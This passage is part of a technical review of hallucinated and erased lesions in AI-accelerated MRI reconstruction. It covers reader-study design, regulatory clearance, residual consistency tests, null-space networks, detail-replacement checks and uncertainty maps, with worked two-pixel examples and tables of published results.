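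A second network, trained on full scans, then searched the images for cancer. The researchers used a network instead of a radiologist because hallucinations are uncommon, so measuring their effect requires very many cases. The network examined 918 sets of images in less than half an hour. The researchers estimate that a radiologist would need two to three weeks.

To measure detection, they plotted the share of marked lesions found against the number of false alarms per patient, and computed the area under the curve between 0.1 and 2.5 false alarms. A perfect detector would have an area of 2.4 on a linear axis. The table shows the results for the 306 test patients, with 95% confidence intervals for the areas.

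| Images | SSIM | Detection area |
|---|---|---|
| Full scan | reference | 1.58 (1.52–1.64) |
| Fourfold, Fourier transform | 0.68 | 1.29 (1.23–1.35) |
| Fourfold, U-Net | 0.78 | 1.33 (1.28–1.39) |
| Eightfold, Fourier transform | 0.51 | 0.95 (0.89–1.01) |
| Eightfold, U-Net | 0.67 | 1.12 (1.07–1.17) |

The U-Net restored the appearance of the images more than their diagnostic value. It raised SSIM at both speeds, but detection remained well below the level of the full scan. Detection was slightly better with the U-Net than with a plain Fourier transform of the same data, although neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.37 at fourfold and 0.067 at eightfold). Most of the loss therefore came from the missing data rather than the U-Net.

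Two rows of the table show the weakness of SSIM especially clearly. The eightfold U-Net images and the fourfold Fourier images had almost the same SSIM, 0.67 and 0.68, but the detector did considerably worse on the U-Net images. A hospital choosing between them by SSIM would miss this difference.

Per patient, the detector flagged 84% of the men with a marked lesion, whether it used the fourfold U-Net images or the full scans. But it also wrongly flagged 46% of the other men with the U-Net images, compared with 25% with the full scans. In one case, the U-Net's image had a subtle break in brightness at the edge of the prostate, and the detector reported a lesion it had not found in the full scan. In another, a lesion it had found in the full scan was no longer detectable.

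It is less certain that a radiologist would make the same errors. The detector had not been trained on U-Net images, so the distribution shift could mislead it even where the anatomy was correct. van Lohuizen and colleagues chose not to retrain it because retraining could teach it to ignore hallucinations, and because radiologists do not retrain for each new technique either. But a radiologist may adjust to a slightly smoother texture more easily than a network.

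To check the detector, a radiologist with more than eight years of experience compared the full and reconstructed images of 30 patients, 15 for whom the detector's findings had changed most after reconstruction and 15 for whom they had changed least. The radiologist judged whether the two sets of images were consistent. Cohen's kappa between the radiologist and the detector was 0.2 at fourfold acceleration and 0.4 at eightfold. The confidence interval at fourfold ran from about −0.1 to 0.5, so the agreement there may have been no better than chance. This is weak support for using the detector in place of a reader, particularly because the 30 cases were the extremes, where agreement should be easiest.

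Another limitation is that the researchers had no raw scanner data and had to simulate k-space from finished images. A fourfold scan on a real scanner with several coils could preserve more of the cancers.

### Studies with better results

Other researchers have found that networks improve detection. Asari, Yasaka and colleagues (2025), in *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases*, studied 47 consecutive patients who had received a contrast agent. Three readers compared ordinary deep-learning reconstruction with a version that also increased the resolution. The higher-resolution version made metastases (tumours that have spread to the brain) easier to detect. In a similar study of 69 patients, *Super-Resolution Deep Learning Reconstruction for T2\*-Weighted Images* (2025), the same group found that it also improved the detection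 of microbleeds, tiny deposits of blood in the brain.

These results are compatible with those of the prostate study because the two studies made different comparisons. Van Lohuizen and colleagues compared fast scans with full ones and found that the fast scans had lost information. Asari and colleagues compared two deep-learning reconstructions of the same scan. Both reconstructions started from the same information, but a radiologist can more easily see a tiny lesion when its edges are sharp. Their results are good evidence for choosing one product setting over another, but they do not show whether either setting is as safe as a conventional scan.

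A stroke study by Altmann and colleagues compared accelerated and conventional MRI. According to the radiology news site AuntMinnie, it included 211 people, 79 with a confirmed stroke. The two techniques were interchangeable on most quality measures, and readers rated the overall quality of the accelerated images higher. Fresh strokes usually stand out on diffusion-weighted MRI, which is sensitive to the movement of water in tissue, so they are an easier test than a faint metastasis a few millimetres wide.

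Readers seem to miss mainly small lesions in reconstructed scans. Haller et al. describe a study of 33 patients with 94 brain metastases, in which readers of AI-accelerated images detected 92%. The lesions most likely to be missed were less than 4 mm wide and took up little contrast agent. The study used an unusual fast protocol, so readers might have missed fewer with a better one. Missing a lesion may not change the treatment of a patient with many known metastases, but it matters much more if that lesion is the only one.

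An average improvement can also hide individual losses. Suppose 100 patients each have one small lesion, and readers find 70 of the lesions on standard scans. A network might reveal 12 of the 30 they missed and erase 4 of the 70 they found. Detection would rise from 70% to 78%, and a report giving only those percentages would make the new method look better without showing that four patients were worse off.

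### Designing a reader study

The example shows why researchers should scan the same patients both ways and report gains and losses separately. If each group contains different patients, researchers can't tell from the results that a lesion is missing. Some losses will occur simply because a radiologist who reads the same scan twice may overlook a lesion the second time. Having radiologists reread the standard scans shows how many losses to expect from this alone.

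Interchangeability studies allow for such inconsistency. They compare how often two readers agree when both use standard scans with how often they agree when one uses the accelerated scan. If the figures are 90% and 87%, the accelerated scan adds three percentage points of disagreement. The researchers decide in advance how much added disagreement is acceptable. A limit of five points may be reasonable for everyday findings, but it would also allow a method that erased a rare, dangerous lesion in one patient out of 100.

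How readers are blinded should depend on the purpose of the reading. In a first round, readers should make a diagnosis from one set of images at a time, in random order and without knowing how the images were made. A gap of several weeks between sets keeps them from remembering the patient. This round imitates clinical work and reveals which errors would go unnoticed. In a second round, readers can compare all the images side by side and decide whether each disagreement was due to a false structure, an erased one, an ordinary artefact or a reader's mistake. The fastMRI radiologists worked roughly as in the second round, so their results cannot show how many of the false vessels would have deceived them in practice.

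Deciding who was right often requires separate information. In their microbleed study, Asari and colleagues used a different type of 3D scan as the reference. Haller et al. describe a patient whose tiny suspected metastases were visible on a standard scan, seemed to vanish on a follow-up made with a commercial AI tool, and were visible again on the next standard scan. Without the third scan, a doctor might have concluded that treatment had worked.

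Whether a reader study can detect hallucinations depends on what the readers are asked to do. In *Optimizing high-resolution knee MRI at 3 tesla*, Deppe, Lerchbaumer and colleagues (2026) had three blinded readers rate 75 standard and 75 deep-learning examinations. The readers used five-point scales for overall quality, visibility of the anatomy, suppression of the fat signal, and two kinds of artefact. Such ratings can help a hospital choose images that are comfortable to read, but a knee image from which a tear had been erased could still receive top marks on every scale. To detect that error, readers have to mark every tear and its position so that researchers can compare the marks with the reference.

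A study also needs many small lesions to catch rare erasures. If a network erases one small lesion in 200, a study with 79 of them has only a 33% chance of including even one erased lesion. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 600 lesions. If one patient in ten has a single such lesion, the study would need about 6,000 patients, unless the researchers select patients who are known to have lesions.

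van Lohuizen and colleagues suggest combining automatic detection with human experts, which would make such numbers more manageable. A detector could examine thousands of image pairs, and radiologists would then review those in which its findings had changed. They should also review a random sample of the other pairs, because a detector may miss the same errors each time. The random sample makes it possible to estimate how many hallucinations the detector overlooked.

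Published studies of commercial products rarely provide this kind of evidence. Haller et al. asked manufacturers for peer-reviewed studies of AI tools that speed up MRI and were cleared in the US or Europe. They received 93 studies, covering about 12,000 patients.

| What the studies assessed | Number of 93 studies |
|---|---|
| Visual image quality | 87 |
| Signal or contrast relative to noise in large regions | 84 |
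| Small lesions, clearly | 27 |
| Small lesions, unclear | 37 |
| Small lesions, not at all | 29 |

Only 18 of 82 studies of scanner manufacturers' own tools clearly assessed small lesions, compared with 9 of 11 studies of independent tools. The manufacturers supplied the list of studies, so it may also leave out less favourable ones.

Haller et al. nevertheless consider hallucinations probably rare at the two- to fourfold accelerations that most commercial tools use. They add that radiologists can often recognise a false structure because its shape is not anatomical or it appears in only one slice or one type of image. This check works better for added structures than for erased ones, since a reader who sees normal tissue has no reason to check the other images. Haller et al. also write that nobody has reported hallucinations from commercial tools used with recommended protocols. That is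 less reassuring given the vanished metastases in their own review and the false signals that Hakim and colleagues found with Deep Resolve Boost, although some of those scans may have used other settings.

### What regulators require

Regulators in the US and the European Union have already allowed these products onto the market. Most AI-accelerated MRI sequences are classed as intermediate risk, which is class II under US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules and class IIa under European rules. Class II devices usually need FDA clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In Europe, an independent organisation called a notified body assesses class IIa devices before they can carry the CE mark. For a tool built into a scanner, the manufacturer typically applies for clearance of a new sequence on that machine.

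A device's class determines how closely regulators review it, but classification does not involve testing for hallucinations. Haller et al. describe no separate hallucination test in either system. They write that many countries have no clear rules on the image quality needed for a given medical question or on how many artefacts are acceptable in a scan. In the US, the American College of Radiology sets image-quality requirements for outpatient MRI through its accreditation programme. Haller et al. call on radiological societies to establish criteria for AI-accelerated MRI. FDA researchers published sFRC, but its publication does not oblige manufacturers to use it.

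Clearance therefore does not guarantee that anyone has counted a product's false and missing lesions. A hospital's settings may also differ from those in the published studies, since some manufacturers let customers choose the strength of the noise reduction during a trial period. AI-accelerated scans can also affect other approved software, such as programs that measure brain volume, most of which obtained clearance with standard scans. In one study of people with multiple sclerosis, AI-accelerated scans lowered the measured volume of the whole brain by 0.9% and raised that of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, by 4%. Healthy people lose about 1% of their brain volume a year, so a switch to faster scans between two appointments could look like a year of shrinkage.

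Haller et al. warn that radiologists might be held legally responsible for judging these tools without having the means to do so. Once the fast sequence replaces the standard one, radiologists have no standard image for comparison. Tools that process finished images still leave the original fast image available, but users of tools built into the scanner often cannot access the data that the network received.

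## Checking a new reconstruction against the measured data

When a patient has had only the fast scan, there is no full-quality image to compare the reconstruction with. Engineers can still check every new image against the measurements, since a correct image has to agree with them to within the noise. This test exposes only errors that contradict the data. For errors that fit the data, Iagaru and colleagues propose that a user check whether a particular detail could be different without noticeably changing the measurements.

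### The residual test

The test has four steps:

- apply the forward operator to the reconstruction x̂, which gives Ax̂, the data that this image would produce without noise;
- subtract this prediction from the real measurements to get the residual, r = y − Ax̂;
- square the entries of r, add them up and divide by s², where s is the standard deviation of the noise in one measurement;
- compare the result with the range that noise alone would produce.

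If x̂ is the true image, the residual consists only of noise. Suppose there are m = 16,384 real measurements with independent Gaussian noise. Each squared entry divided by s² averages 1, so the sum averages 16,384. It follows a chi-square distribution with a standard deviation of √(2m), or about 181. (A k-space sample is a complex number, so it counts as two real measurements.)

Engineers used this test, known as Morozov's discrepancy principle, long before neural networks reconstructed images. They use it to choose the weight λ of a hand-written penalty. Even the true image leaves a residual as large as the noise, so it is not reasonable to aim for a smaller one, as *Regularization of Inverse Problems* (2020) explains. *Closed-Form Projection Method for Regularizing a Function Defined by a Discrete Set* (2018) describes a sum within one standard deviation of m as quite reasonable and a sum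 more than two away as suspect. In this example, sums below 16,022 or above 16,746 are suspect. About 5% of correct images would fall outside these limits by chance, or about five slices in a scan of 100. With limits three standard deviations from the mean (16,384 ± 543), only about one correct slice in 370 would fail.

### How large a false detail can pass

Suppose the reconstruction is correct except for a false detail d. The residual is then the noise minus Ad, and its squared norm averages 16,384 s² + ‖Ad‖². This average stays within the three-standard-deviation limit if the detail's measured energy, ‖Ad‖², is below roughly 543 s². The test can miss such a detail because it adds up the noise from all 16,384 measurements, and variation in that sum can hide a small change.

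A test aimed at one suspected detail is much more sensitive. It compares the residual with the pattern that the detail would leave in the data:

c = Σ rᵢ(Ad)ᵢ / (s‖Ad‖).

If the image is correct, c varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If the image contains the false detail, c averages −‖Ad‖/s, so a measured energy ‖Ad‖² of about 9 s² is enough to shift c by three standard deviations on average. The table gives the average shifts in standard deviations.

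| Measured energy of the false detail | Shift in the general test | Shift in the targeted test |
|---|---|---|
| 9 s² | 0.05 | 3 |
| 100 s² | 0.55 | 10 |
| 543 s² | 3 | 23 |

The middle row corresponds to the tumour in the earlier example, whose measurement was about ten times as large as the noise in a single value. The general test would almost always miss that tumour, while the targeted test would almost always detect it.

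The targeted test requires the user to specify d, and it assumes that the rest of the image is correct. A radiologist who doubts a blood vessel can edit it out and use the difference between the two images as d. If the reconstruction has erased a lesion, the radiologist has to guess its shape and position. Testing many guesses also produces false alarms. If the software tests 10,000 candidate details on a correct image, about 27 will exceed three standard deviations by chance.

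Both tests depend on an accurate value of s. In the general test, a 1.7% error in s shifts the sum by about as much as the margin of 543. If the estimate is 1.7% too low, about half of all correct images will fail, while an estimate equally too high means a false detail can have twice the measured energy and still pass.

The expected residual is also smaller if the software fitted the image to the same data, because the fit matches some of the noise. For example, a least-squares fit with 4,000 freely adjustable values reduces the expected sum from 16,384 to 12,384. *Hybrid and iteratively reweighted regularization by unbiased predictive risk and weighted GCV* (2015) makes a similar correction when software solves a smaller version of the problem. A neural network has no such simple count of adjustable values, so its developer could instead simulate noisy scans of known images, reconstruct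 them with the network and record how large the residual usually is.

If the last step of a reconstruction forces the image to match the data exactly, the residual is zero for every patient and the test cannot detect errors. Engineers could withhold some measurements from the reconstruction and test the image against them. But this leaves less data for reconstructing the image, and a large residual would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the network made an avoidable error or that the remaining data did not determine the withheld values.

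### Errors that leave no trace in the residual

Adding a null-space detail to the image does not change Ax̂, so the residual stays the same, and every output in the two-pixel example passes the check.

A detail outside the null space can also pass if the scanner records it weakly. If a structure has an energy of 1,000,000 s² in the image and the scanner records it with a gain of 0.01, its measured energy is only 100 s², well within the limit of the general test. *Data-proximal null-space networks for inverse problems* (Frikel, Göppel and Haltmeier, 2023) discusses an extreme case, CT with a limited range of viewing angles. In the paper's mathematical model, a scan of an object of limited size has no null space, yet some features are practically invisible in the data.

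Kim and colleagues compared the two kinds of error in the brain images where they had planted hallucinations. The table shows the mean squared error within the altered patches, first in the data predicted from the images and then in the images themselves.

| Images | Error in the predicted data | Error in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion reconstructions | 0.006 | 0.022 |
| Planted errors that contradict the data | 0.039 | 0.058 |
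| Planted errors that agree with the data | 0.003 | 0.041 |

A residual test could detect the first kind of planted error. An image with the second kind would score better on the test than an ordinary reconstruction, although its error was almost twice as large. Kim and colleagues designed the images to have these properties, so the figures show that such errors are possible but not how often networks make them.

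### Why built-in consistency is not a cure

Designers can build consistency with the measured data into the reconstruction method instead of checking the output afterwards. In *CNN-Based Projected Gradient Descent for Consistent Image Reconstruction*, Gupta, Jin and colleagues (2017) alternated a network with steps that adjust the image to fit the data more closely.

*Do CNNs solve the CT inverse problem?* (2020) shows how large the errors of a network without such steps can be. A U-Net was given crude CT images of simulated breasts, each with 262,144 pixels computed from 65,536 noise-free measurements. Its output looked accurate, but the largest pixel error was as big as the contrast between fat and glandular tissue. A total-variation reconstruction, fitted to the same measurements, recovered the image almost perfectly. The U-Net's errors were therefore avoidable, because the measurements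 and the simple structure of the images were enough to determine the answer. However, the simulated breasts had large uniform areas, which suit total variation, so it might not outperform the U-Net on patients.

The strictest remedy is a null-space network, which *Deep Null Space Learning for Inverse Problems* (2018) introduced. It starts from z = A⁺y, where the pseudoinverse A⁺ reconstructs the measured part of the image and leaves the null-space part at zero. The output is

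x̂ = z + (I − A⁺A)N(z),

where N is a neural network and I − A⁺A removes everything from its proposal except the null-space part. The output therefore predicts exactly the same data as z, whatever the network proposes. In the two-pixel example, z is (5, 5). If the network proposes adding 8 to the first pixel, the projection turns (8, 0) into (4, −4) and the output is (9, 1). A healthy patient now appears to have a lesion, and the residual is zero.

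Haltmeier and Hwang (2026) argue in *Data-Consistent Learning of Inverse Problems* that hallucinations that contradict the measured data are unacceptable, but that those that agree with it are "to some extent, unavoidable". Any method has to choose among images that fit the data, and a choice that correctly removes artefacts from one class of images may create a hallucination in another. They also note that the starting image may be inconsistent with the data, which happens when software applies filtered back-projection, a formula for complete CT data, to an incomplete scan. A null-space network would preserve that mismatch.

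Granstedt and colleagues note that strict consistency prevents a network from removing noise from the measured part of the image, because the network may not alter that part. Softer constraints allow noise removal, but they do not know whether the trade-off is worthwhile in many medical uses, and they conclude that none of the remedies they discuss prevents hallucinations. Frikel and colleagues designed networks that may change the predicted data by up to a fixed amount β. In limited-angle CT, these networks did substantially better than null-space networks. However, β limits only how far the predicted data can move from those of the starting image, so it does not guarantee a smaller residual or limit changes in the null space.

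A network can also be unstable even when its images are consistent with the measured data. The two-pixel network that had memorised its training images produced outputs that agreed with their readings to within a little noise, but a change of 0.03 in the reading switched the diagnosis. VarNet compares its image with the measurements at every stage, yet Buğday and colleagues provoked false details in its images with very small perturbations.

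### When the assumed operator is wrong

The residual test treats A as known, but in a real scan the software has to estimate part of it. If that estimate is wrong, even the true image leaves a residual larger than the noise. Suppose the norm of the noise-free data is 20 times that of the noise. A 1% error in the predicted data then has an energy of about 655 s², so the true image's residual would usually exceed the three-standard-deviation limit.

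Software that fits an image to the data with the wrong operator may also add false structure that compensates for the operator's error, so the incorrect image passes the check. Changing the network does not solve this problem, because every method that uses the wrong operator has the same error.

In MRI, receiver coil sensitivities are a common source of error. According to *Stable Deep MRI Reconstruction using Generative Priors* (2022), they are generally unknown, and most methods estimate them from extra measurements at the centre of k-space. Those measurements take time, during which the patient may move, and they contain no fine detail. *Implicit Neural Representation-Based MRI Reconstruction Method with Sensitivity Map Constraints* (2025) reports that two common estimation methods lose fine detail and often give inaccurate values. *A Faithful Deep Sensitivity Estimation for Accelerated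 Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2022) points out that most deep-learning methods nevertheless rely on sensitivities estimated beforehand and ignore their inaccuracy.

Wang and colleagues' network estimates the coil sensitivities and the image together, which can improve both but can also hide errors. Each coil records the product of its sensitivity and the image, so if the network makes a patch of the image too bright and every coil's sensitivity there too low by the same factor, the errors cancel and leave no residual. Requiring the sensitivities to vary smoothly limits this effect more for small details than for broad changes in brightness.

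Movement during the scan changes the operator too. Singh, Dey and colleagues (2023), in *Data Consistent Deep Rigid MRI Motion Correction*, studied brain scans that the scanner records in six batches, called shots. They wrote the operator for coil i as

A_i(m) = Σ U_s F C_i M_s(m), summed over the shots s.

Here M_s shifts and rotates the image to the head's position during shot s, C_i applies the coil's sensitivity, F is the Fourier transform and U_s selects the samples recorded in that shot. The movement m contains two shifts and a rotation for each shot, 18 numbers in total. The software searches for the values of m that give the smallest residual and rejects the image if the squared residual still exceeds 5% of the total k-space energy.

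In simulated scans, this rule rejected 15 cases, including most of those with badly estimated movement. In nine of the 15, the head had moved between the second and third shots, which split the strongest data between two positions. The rule is much less sensitive to errors in fine detail. The last two shots came mostly from the edge of k-space, and each had only about a thousandth of the energy of the strongest shot. The data predicted from an image could therefore be completely wrong for both shots, and the error would still stay below 5%. Dividing each squared error by the variance of its noise, as in the general test, keeps the strongest signals from determining the limit.

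A large residual therefore shows that the image, the noise estimate or the operator is wrong, but not which. Many users cannot run the test because it requires the raw measurements. Some products receive only finished images, in which the scanner has already combined the coils and usually discarded part of the signal. Comparing such a product's output with its input shows what the network changed, but not whether the input was correct. Satellite images are easier to check because the coarse image is itself the measurement, so anyone who knows how the sensor blurs the scene can test a sharpened version against it.

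### Asking whether one detail can be trusted

Iagaru and colleagues designed their procedure for a user who has the measurements y and a reconstruction z but no reference. A radiologist might ask whether the network could have missed a cyst at a certain place, or a satellite analyst whether a building is really there. The procedure tries to construct a second realistic image that fits the same data but gives a different answer:

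- check that z looks realistic and passes the residual test, and reject it if it does not;
- find a replacement detail in another image x′ and move it to the region in question;
- compute the change d = x′ − z inside that region, and set d to zero elsewhere;
- project d onto the null space, which removes everything that would alter the noise-free data;
- add the projected change to z and blend its edges into the surroundings.

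For single-coil MRI, the software projects d by taking its Fourier transform, setting the samples at the recorded positions to zero and transforming back. To remove a detail rather than add one, the user pastes a plain area over it. Blending slightly changes the predicted data again, but Iagaru and colleagues found that with good techniques the difference is usually comparable to noise.

The user then looks at the new image. If it is realistic and differs from z in a way that matters, it could be the true image, and the user cannot tell from the data which of the two is right. If it is realistic but looks much like z, the projection has removed most of the replacement, so the scanner would have recorded that replacement. If it no longer looks like real anatomy or a real landscape, the projection has damaged the replacement. In the last two cases, Iagaru and colleagues conclude that the user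 can trust z on that detail.

That conclusion covers only the version of the detail that the user tried. In the two-pixel example, let z be (5, 5) and take the lesion from (9, 1). If the user selects only the first pixel, the change is (4, 0), which the projection turns into (2, −2), and the new image is (7, 3). No patient looks like that, so the user would wrongly conclude that the scan could not have missed the lesion. Selecting both pixels gives (4, −4), which the projection leaves unchanged, and the new image is (9, 1). The procedure is also stricter than the noise requires, because the projection allows no change in the data, whereas the detail-transfer theorems show that a false detail can go unnoticed if it changes the data only slightly. A failed replacement is therefore only weak evidence that the detail is safe, although a successful one is strong evidence of ambiguity.

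### Brain scans and satellite images

Iagaru and colleagues tried the procedure on fastMRI brain images with simulated single-coil scans at an acceleration factor of 8. They added blood vessels to one image, removed some from another, replaced the central ventricle (a fluid-filled cavity) in a third and added a pineal cyst, a small sac deep in the brain, to a fourth. All four new images looked realistic. They then simulated scans of these images and reconstructed the data with a U-Net. None of the changes was visible in the reconstructions, so if the patient had really had the cyst, the U-Net would have erased it.

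A larger abnormality, labelled as a mass in the dataset, was much harder to hide. Part of it lay in the component that the scanner records, so the projected version looked very different from the original. No method that agrees with the data could add or remove the original mass unnoticed. It was unclear whether the projected version still looked realistic, but if it did, the U-Net would have missed it too. The mass was probably harder to hide than thin vessels because the scan recorded the 22 central lines of k-space, which describe large shapes, while most of the information about thin vessels lies further out.

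In one simulated example with a missed abnormality, adding noise to the data did not reveal the error. The researchers reconstructed the original data and ten noisy copies. Within the affected region, all 11 outputs were more than 90 times closer to the first, incorrect reconstruction than to the true image.

These hand-picked examples do not show how often a scan hides a cyst. For a larger test, the researchers automatically replaced the central ventricle, which is in nearly the same place in most brains, to generate 2,000 pairs of images. They did not know the true noise level, so they set signal-to-noise limits of 30 for the match between the two sets of data and 26 for the match between each reconstruction and its data. They also discarded pairs whose reconstructions differed too much relative to the size of the detail. This left 1,686 pairs.

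For each pair, any method must be wrong about at least one ventricle by at least half the difference between them. The U-Net's worst error usually exceeded this minimum but was of the same order of magnitude, and its output usually matched neither ventricle. The researchers constructed the 1,686 pairs to be ambiguous and assumed that the altered brains were realistic, so the pairs do not represent a hallucination rate of 84%. The single-coil simulation also leaves more ambiguity than a hospital scan with several coils and a lower acceleration factor.

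The satellite examples used Sentinel-2 images, sharpened from 10 to 2.5 metres per pixel. In one, the researchers replaced buildings in good condition with dilapidated ones. The projection left this change almost intact, so nobody could determine the buildings' condition from the coarse image alone. In the other, they tried to remove a group of houses, but the projection only blurred them and the result hardly looked realistic. An analyst could therefore trust that a similar structure stood there, but not every detail of its appearance.

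### How much depends on the user

The procedure checks only the details that someone chooses to test. A radiologist who tests for a cyst learns nothing about a small stroke elsewhere. Someone also has to judge whether each new image is realistic, and experts may disagree, as two did when Kim and colleagues asked them to mark hallucinated areas. Even an image that convinces a radiologist may show a combination of features that no patient has.

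Even if both images are realistic, the procedure does not show which is more likely. For a reading of 10 in the two-pixel example, it would produce the lesion as an alternative to healthy tissue whether one patient in ten had it or one in a million. A user who applied it to every small feature of an eightfold scan might find most of them doubtful, which would not help much in deciding what to do next. The procedure is more useful for a specific question whose answer would change the treatment. For example, if the scan cannot rule out a cyst, the doctor can order a slower scan of that area.

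The calculation also requires a known linear operator, and an error in the assumed coil sensitivities affects it as it affects the residual test. With such an error, a replacement that seems invisible may clearly affect the real data.

Hospitals could do some of this work before using a fast scan, because the null space depends mainly on the sampling pattern and the coils, not the patient. They could add lesions of different sizes, shapes and positions to full-quality images, project the changes onto the null space, and mix the results with unaltered images. Radiologists would then judge the images without knowing which had been altered. This would give the hospital an estimate of which lesions the scan can miss that depends less on one person's opinion. The hospital would have to repeat the exercise for each acceleration factor and coil arrangement.

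## Drawing several reconstructions and comparing them

Pasting a replacement detail into a reconstruction tests one suspicion at a time. Software can instead produce several reconstructions of the same scan and mark the places where they differ, so nobody has to choose a detail in advance. For T images, the usual measure of disagreement in pixel i is the standard deviation

s_i = √(Σ (x̂_{t,i} − x̄_i)² / (T − 1)), summed over t = 1, …, T,

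where x̂_{t,i} is the pixel's value in image t and x̄_i is its average over the images. What a high or low value means depends on how the software makes the images differ.

### Which uncertainty each method captures

A pixel can be uncertain because the measurements are noisy, because several realistic images fit them, or because the network had too few similar training images to learn the right output. The usual labels do not separate these causes cleanly. *Beyond Accuracy* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides uncertainty into aleatoric, which comes from noise, and epistemic, which comes from limited information. It counts both an ambiguous scan and a wrong prior as epistemic, although resolving the ambiguity takes more measurements and correcting the prior takes better training.

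An ensemble is a set of networks of the same design, each trained from different random starting weights. Differences between their reconstructions reflect uncertainty left by limited training data. If the networks minimise squared error, these differences do not reveal that several images could fit the same measurement, because every network approximates the same posterior average. In the two-pixel example, with enough training data, every network returns (5.4, 4.6) for a reading of 10, so the spread is zero even though one patient in ten has a lesion.

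Dropout at test time approximates an ensemble with less computation. The software runs one network many times, switching off a random set of its internal units each time, and computes the spread of the outputs. This spread also mainly reflects gaps in what the network has learned, but its size depends partly on the share of units the engineer chooses to switch off.

Other networks output the spread directly. A mean-variance network returns an average μ and a variance v for each pixel, and training minimises

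(x − μ)²/v + log v.

The first term penalises a variance that is too small for the errors, and the second penalises one that is too large. With enough training data, v approaches the posterior variance, so it reflects both noise and ambiguity. In the two-pixel example, v is 1.44 for each pixel, a standard deviation of 1.2.

An interval network returns a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and uses the width u − l as its measure of uncertainty. Training minimises

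max(x − u, 0)² + max(l − x, 0)² + β(u − l),

where β sets the penalty for wide intervals. This penalty can exclude rare details. With β = 0.1, the best upper limit for the first pixel is 8.5 when 10% of patients have the lesion, close to the lesion's value of 9. If the share falls to about 1%, the upper limit drops to around 5, the value in healthy tissue.

Repeated samples from a diffusion model approximate the posterior, so their spread captures noise and ambiguity as judged by the learned prior. They do not reveal the model's ignorance, because every sample comes from the same trained network. Engineers can measure both by training several diffusion models and sampling from each:

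total variance = average variance within a model + variance between the models' averages.

Suppose two models, trained on different small groups of patients, give the two-pixel lesion probabilities of 5% and 15%. For the first pixel, the variance within a model averages 1.40. The two models' averages for that pixel are 5.2 and 5.6, so the variance between models is 0.04. More training data could remove the variance between models, but removing the variance within them would require another measurement.

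### How many samples a rare lesion needs

If the posterior gives a lesion a probability p, then k independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)^k. When p is 10%, ten samples all miss the lesion with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Bringing this below 5% takes 29 samples, because k has to exceed log 0.05 / log(1 − p), which is 28.4 in this case. A lesion with a probability of 1% takes 299 samples, and one with a probability of 0.1% takes about 3,000.

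Morshuis, Schlarmann and colleagues note in *Mind the Detail* (2025) that a diffusion model can take several minutes to produce one image. At three minutes each, 29 samples of a single slice take almost an hour and a half. Even 29 samples give only a rough estimate of a lesion's posterior probability. If one of them shows the lesion, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 18%.

### Does the spread predict the error?

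For any set of reconstructions and a true image x,

average of ‖x̂_t − x‖² = ‖x̄ − x‖² + average of ‖x̂_t − x̄‖².

The spread measures only the last term. The first term on the right is the error of the average image, which nobody can compute without the true image. If the images are samples from the correct posterior, the two terms are about equal when averaged over many patients, but they can differ greatly for one patient. Every patient with a reading of 10 has a spread of 1.2 in the first pixel, but the average image is wrong there by 0.4 if the patient is healthy and by 3.6 if the patient has the lesion. A correct spread can therefore show where errors are likely, but not which patients have a wrong image.

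Macdonald, März and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Neural Networks as Instability Detectors for Image Reconstructions*, tested whether such measures respond to provoked errors. The tasks were removing noise from photographs and reconstructing CT scans with 30° of viewing angles missing, the latter using a U-Net trained on eight patients and tested on one. In one experiment, the researchers searched for small perturbations that damaged a 50-by-50-pixel square. In another, they introduced content absent from the training images, either a different kind of noise in half of a photograph or the silhouette of a dove in a CT scan. The table shows how strongly the change in each uncertainty map correlated with the location of the damage or the unfamiliar content, where 1 is a perfect match.

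| Method | Photographs, perturbation | Photographs, new noise | CT, perturbation | CT, dove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval network | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Mean-variance network | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Dropout | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.26 |

The interval network did best in three of the four tests, but its correlations in CT were only moderate. The comparison also makes detection look easier than it is. Macdonald and colleagues subtracted the map for the unaltered input from the map for the altered one, but a hospital has no unaltered version of a patient's scan. The damaged squares in the CT images were also obvious, unlike a realistic false vessel.

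More recent results are encouraging for some abnormalities. *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* (2026) shows learned uncertainty maps that resembled the actual error in three knee scans at an acceleration factor of 4 and had high values over the diseased areas of an abnormal brain. Morshuis and colleagues cite a similar finding by Küstner and colleagues, whose ensemble produced reconstructions that differed most in regions with disease. Disease is rare in training data, so the networks had fewer examples of it to learn from. These examples do not establish how often a map shows low uncertainty where the network has erased a lesion.

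### Are the reported probabilities correct?

Researchers can also test a sampler's probabilities on known images. They draw a region around the average that contains 90% of the samples, and count how often the true image lies inside. If the probabilities are correct, it will be inside 90% of the time. *Do Bayesian imaging methods report trustworthy probabilities?* (Thong, Kemajou Mbakam and Pereyra, 2024) applies this test to five methods, with 2,500 repetitions using slightly blurred, noisy photographs of 96 by 96 pixels.

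| Method | Coverage, 80% target | Coverage, 90% target | Coverage, 99% target | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian prior | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 30.1 |
| Total variation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 31.7 |
| Learned convex penalty | 91.2% | 91.7% | 94.1% | 32.0 |
| Learned denoiser (PnP-ULA) | 89.6% | 90.7% | 93.1% | 33.0 |
| Diffusion model (DDRM) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 43.0 |

The diffusion model had by far the highest PSNR, but its 90% regions never contained the true image. Total variation's regions were so wide that they always contained it. PnP-ULA's coverage was close to the 90% target, but partly by luck, since it rose by only 3.5 percentage points as the target went from 80% to 99%.

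A small error in the spread can reduce coverage to zero because the test combines thousands of pixels. Suppose the 9,216 pixels have independent Gaussian errors and a model's standard deviation is 1. Its 90% region has a squared radius of about 9,390. If the true standard deviation is 1.05, the squared distance to the true image averages 10,161 and almost never falls below 9,390. Real pixels are not independent, which makes the test less severe, but whole-image coverage is still little guide to any one lesion, because a sampler could have correct coverage and never show the lesion.

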